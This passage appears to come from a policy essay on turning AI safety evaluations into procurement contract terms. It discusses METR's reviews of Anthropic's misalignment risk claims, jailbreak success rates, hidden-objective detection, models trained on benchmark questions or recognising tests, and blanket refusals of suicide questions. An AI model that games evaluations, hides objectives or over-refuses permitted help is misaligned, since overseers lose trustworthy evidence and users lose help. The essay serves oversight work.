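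A buyer can also limit the harm a model could do without first determining its goals. For example, an agency could require a person to approve anything its email assistant sends, and could block the assistant's access to other systems. Researchers call this approach AI control. Seth and Sankarapu regard it as answering a separate question, since it concerns the safeguards around a model rather than the model itself. For many purchases, though, the safeguards are the part the agency can inspect, and a contract can already specify them.

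An honest assessor can sign a statement that they found no sign of a hidden objective in their tests. If a contract requires a statement that the model has no hidden objective, assessors will either refuse to sign or overstate their evidence.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues for this kind of claim when it makes a fairly serious effort. One of the report's main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning unnoticed dangerous aims that affect a model's behaviour widely, is very unlikely. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of how they behave. The claim matters a great deal because Anthropic thinks its other defences are only "somewhat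 likely" to prevent a catastrophe if this claim is wrong.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

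Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

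So expert outsiders could check the reasoning, correct the description of the monitoring and judge the overall risk, but they could not confirm that misalignment was absent. Their reassurance also goes out of date quickly. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, its successor may be more capable and therefore less safe, so a buyer shouldn't apply the July verdict to the successor.

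METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR but then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even in unredacted form, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

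A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

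A public buyer that required a review like these would therefore receive the conclusion and perhaps less than half of the reasoning behind it. The buyer could ask that officials with security clearance be allowed to read the full version, or at least require a list of what the developer had removed, like the one METR provided.

The terms on which outside evaluators work inside AI companies are still unsettled. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes "embedded evaluators", who would have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they examine. A government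 could write that rule into a contract without waiting for better science.

### From a method to a contract term

A research method usually has to pass through several hands before a contracting officer can use it.

First, other people need to be able to run the test. AISI's Inspect, which the institute released as free, open-source software in 2024, makes this possible for behavioural tests. The tester supplies a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works through them and which tools it may use, and a "scorer" that grades the results. A council could use Inspect to test three suppliers' models on 500 old benefit claims under identical conditions. This matters because a model that may search the web or try ten times will often do better than one that may not.

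Shared software makes a test repeatable but doesn't improve bad questions. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic found that results can change depending on whether the questions are multiple-choice and even how the answer options are arranged. The company recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty and check AI graders against human experts.

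The next stage is to validate a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI, measures how models handle chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or a weapons programme. The government chose chemistry as the starting point, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem* that chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them before they were included.

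Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. The models often identified a question as open to misuse but usually answered it anyway. Their ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

These findings are useful, and Sehwag suggests that assessments of this kind could help procurement teams, but it isn't obvious how a contract should use them. High accuracy can help a poisoner as well as a university chemist, so requiring a minimum score would reward the risk, while setting a maximum would penalise a good chemistry tool. A better term might require a model to refuse more often as the experts' rating of danger rises, which the models tested so far do not do.

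Any pass mark would also have to allow for chance. A score of 67% on 600 questions has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so a pass mark of 65% would not reliably separate a model whose true score is 67% from one whose true score is 64%. A buyer would also want to know how Scale graded the answers, which its announcement does not explain.

Scale and CAISSI signed their agreement in February 2025 and published the benchmark 20 months later, in October 2026. Work that takes this long needs funding. Britain's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which the government announced in its assurance roadmap, is meant to support new assurance tools. If developing and validating a test costs £500,000, the fund would pay for 22 tests. The fund's effect on the market will depend heavily on whether winners have to let competing assessors use what they build.

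Turning a benchmark into a standard also requires agreement on exactly what to measure, which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, specialises in. In a 2023 study of facial recognition software used by police, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups when the match threshold was 0.6. At lower thresholds, the software produced more false alerts for Black people. If a contract asked only for "unbiased" software, the same product could pass or fail depending on the threshold, which an officer can change. Naming the threshold in the contract makes the requirement enforceable.

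Tests of safeguards need the same precision. The company Gray Swan measures how often an attacker's attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of success in one attempt at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 25% chance against the second. Both models would meet a clause that required "a success rate below 6%", and the buyers who wrote it might not realise how much risk from repeated attempts they had accepted.

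A usable contract term would name the model version, the test and its edition, the number of attempts, who runs the test, and the margin of error. It would also require a new test result when the supplier replaces the model. Current American clauses require only that the supplier give notice of the replacement.

### When the requirement comes first

Governments sometimes write a requirement before anyone has a method for meeting it. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a high-risk system's output, but sets no measure of how faithful an explanation must be. As Seth and Sankarapu point out, a supplier can satisfy a lenient reading with a saliency map, a picture highlighting the parts of the input that seem to have influenced the answer. The map may reveal little about how the model reached that answer.

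Rules that accept weak evidence tend to keep accepting it, which is the lock-in that Simcoe and Toffel warned about. Seth and Sankarapu describe three pressures that favour simple tests: the rush to release products, competition between countries, and the relative ease of running such tests. They expect each new law to accept the same kind of evidence as the last, though they present this as likely, not proven.

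A contract worth millions also gives developers a reason to train for the test. If the tender names a public list of questions, a developer can add them to the training data and raise the score without changing how the model treats other questions. Even an honest developer will improve whatever the buyer measures. A rule that rewards refusals, for instance, encourages developers to build models that refuse questions about poisons from students and nurses as well as from poisoners. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and so would score well on refusals, but would fail to direct a person in crisis to help.

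A certificate based on a weak test can be worse than none if it makes people less careful. Suppose an AI benefits assistant wrongly proposes refusing 4% of claims and caseworkers catch three-quarters of these mistakes, so 1% of claimants wrongly lose money. If the agency stops checking the assistant's work because it has been certified, that figure rises to 4%.

Waiting for a perfect test also has a downside, because assessors, like California's architects, may not invest until they see demand from customers. The difficulty is creating that demand without locking buyers into today's methods.

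### Staged requirements, private tests and expiry dates

One approach is to let the consequences grow as the evidence improves:

| State of the test | What the contract asks for | Effect on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| One team has published a method | Disclosure of whether the supplier used it, and the result | None, whatever the result |
| Several teams have reproduced the results | A result from an independent assessor | Extra points when the buyer scores bids |
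| A validated benchmark predicts problems in real use | A minimum result, repeated after major changes | No contract without it |

Activation patching would belong in the first row, while a test of accuracy on a benefits agency's own past cases could go straight to the third. The disclosure stage also produces data for setting a sensible pass mark later. However, suppliers may not bother with a test that has no consequences, so the government should announce in advance what would move a test to the next stage. It would then have to follow through on what it announced, which the Pentagon did not do with CMMC.

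Keeping test questions private helps prevent developers from training models on them. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, and Scale AI held back DualChem's data. For an earlier benchmark, *Fortress*, Scale published 500 of roughly 1,010 hostile prompts and kept others private. A model that does much better on the public prompts than on equally difficult private ones was probably trained on the public ones. *Fortress* also pairs each hostile prompt with a harmless one, so a model can't do well on both by refusing everything.

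Keeping test questions private creates its own problems. If the tester sends the questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record them, so the contract should forbid the developer from keeping them or training on them. Suppliers that fail will want to see what they got wrong, but the tester can't reuse questions it has shown them. The tester can replace a fifth of the questions each year, but then has to show that the new ones are equally hard. None of these measures prevents a model from recognising an unfamiliar question as a test.

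A cheaper option is to give the benchmark an expiry date. A contract could accept it for two years, after which the buyer would have to renew it on fresh evidence or drop it. That evidence might show that scores still differ between models, and that models with better scores cause fewer problems in use. Officials are already familiar with the idea, because OMB's neutrality memo has an expiry date. But a short life discourages assessors from investing and makes assessments more expensive for suppliers, because both have less time to recover their costs. If the test were in an annex that a technical body could update, buyers would not have to rewrite every contract when it changed, but the body would need to give suppliers enough notice to prepare.

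### Paying for tests that do not exist yet

None of these measures will produce a test for hidden objectives, because they all require a good enough test to start with, and nobody has one yet. A government could offer a prize for developing one, or promise to buy the results.

A prize pays once for a method that meets a published goal, and the organiser can require the winner to release the method for everyone to use. Prizes suit problems that a small team might solve, but the team has to cover its own costs until it wins. The prize also doesn't pay for keeping the test up to date afterwards.

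In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy assessments from a firm that develops a suitable test, and pays nothing if every firm fails. Suppose it promises to buy 100 assessments at £50,000 each from the first firm whose test meets its specification. If each assessment costs £15,000 to carry out, the successful firm earns £3.5 million before development costs. A firm that would have to spend £1.5 million on development, with a 40% chance of success, has an expected return of £1.4 million, so it won't try. If the government promises to buy 120 assessments, the expected return rises to £1.68 million and the attempt becomes worthwhile.

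The best-known precedent is a 2009 pledge by five countries and the Gates Foundation to buy $1.5 billion of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers later supplied the vaccines on a large scale, but the vaccines were already at a late stage of development when the pledge was made. The scheme is therefore better evidence that a purchase commitment can expand production than that it can bring about a discovery. A test for hidden objectives still requires a discovery, so grants such as those of the Alignment Project are probably the better tool until a promising method appears, and a purchase commitment could follow then.

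Both prizes and commitments need a way to decide who has succeeded. The organiser could adapt the blind exercise that Seth and Sankarapu cite, training hidden objectives into some models and not others, then testing which entrants can tell them apart. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 29 GPU-hours, so 100 such models would take about 2,900, well within a single Gateway award. An entrant that found 45 of 50 planted objectives and wrongly flagged two of the 50 clean models would have demonstrated a capability that no purchaser can buy today. The entrant would still have to show that its method works on objectives that nobody planted, which may be harder to find.
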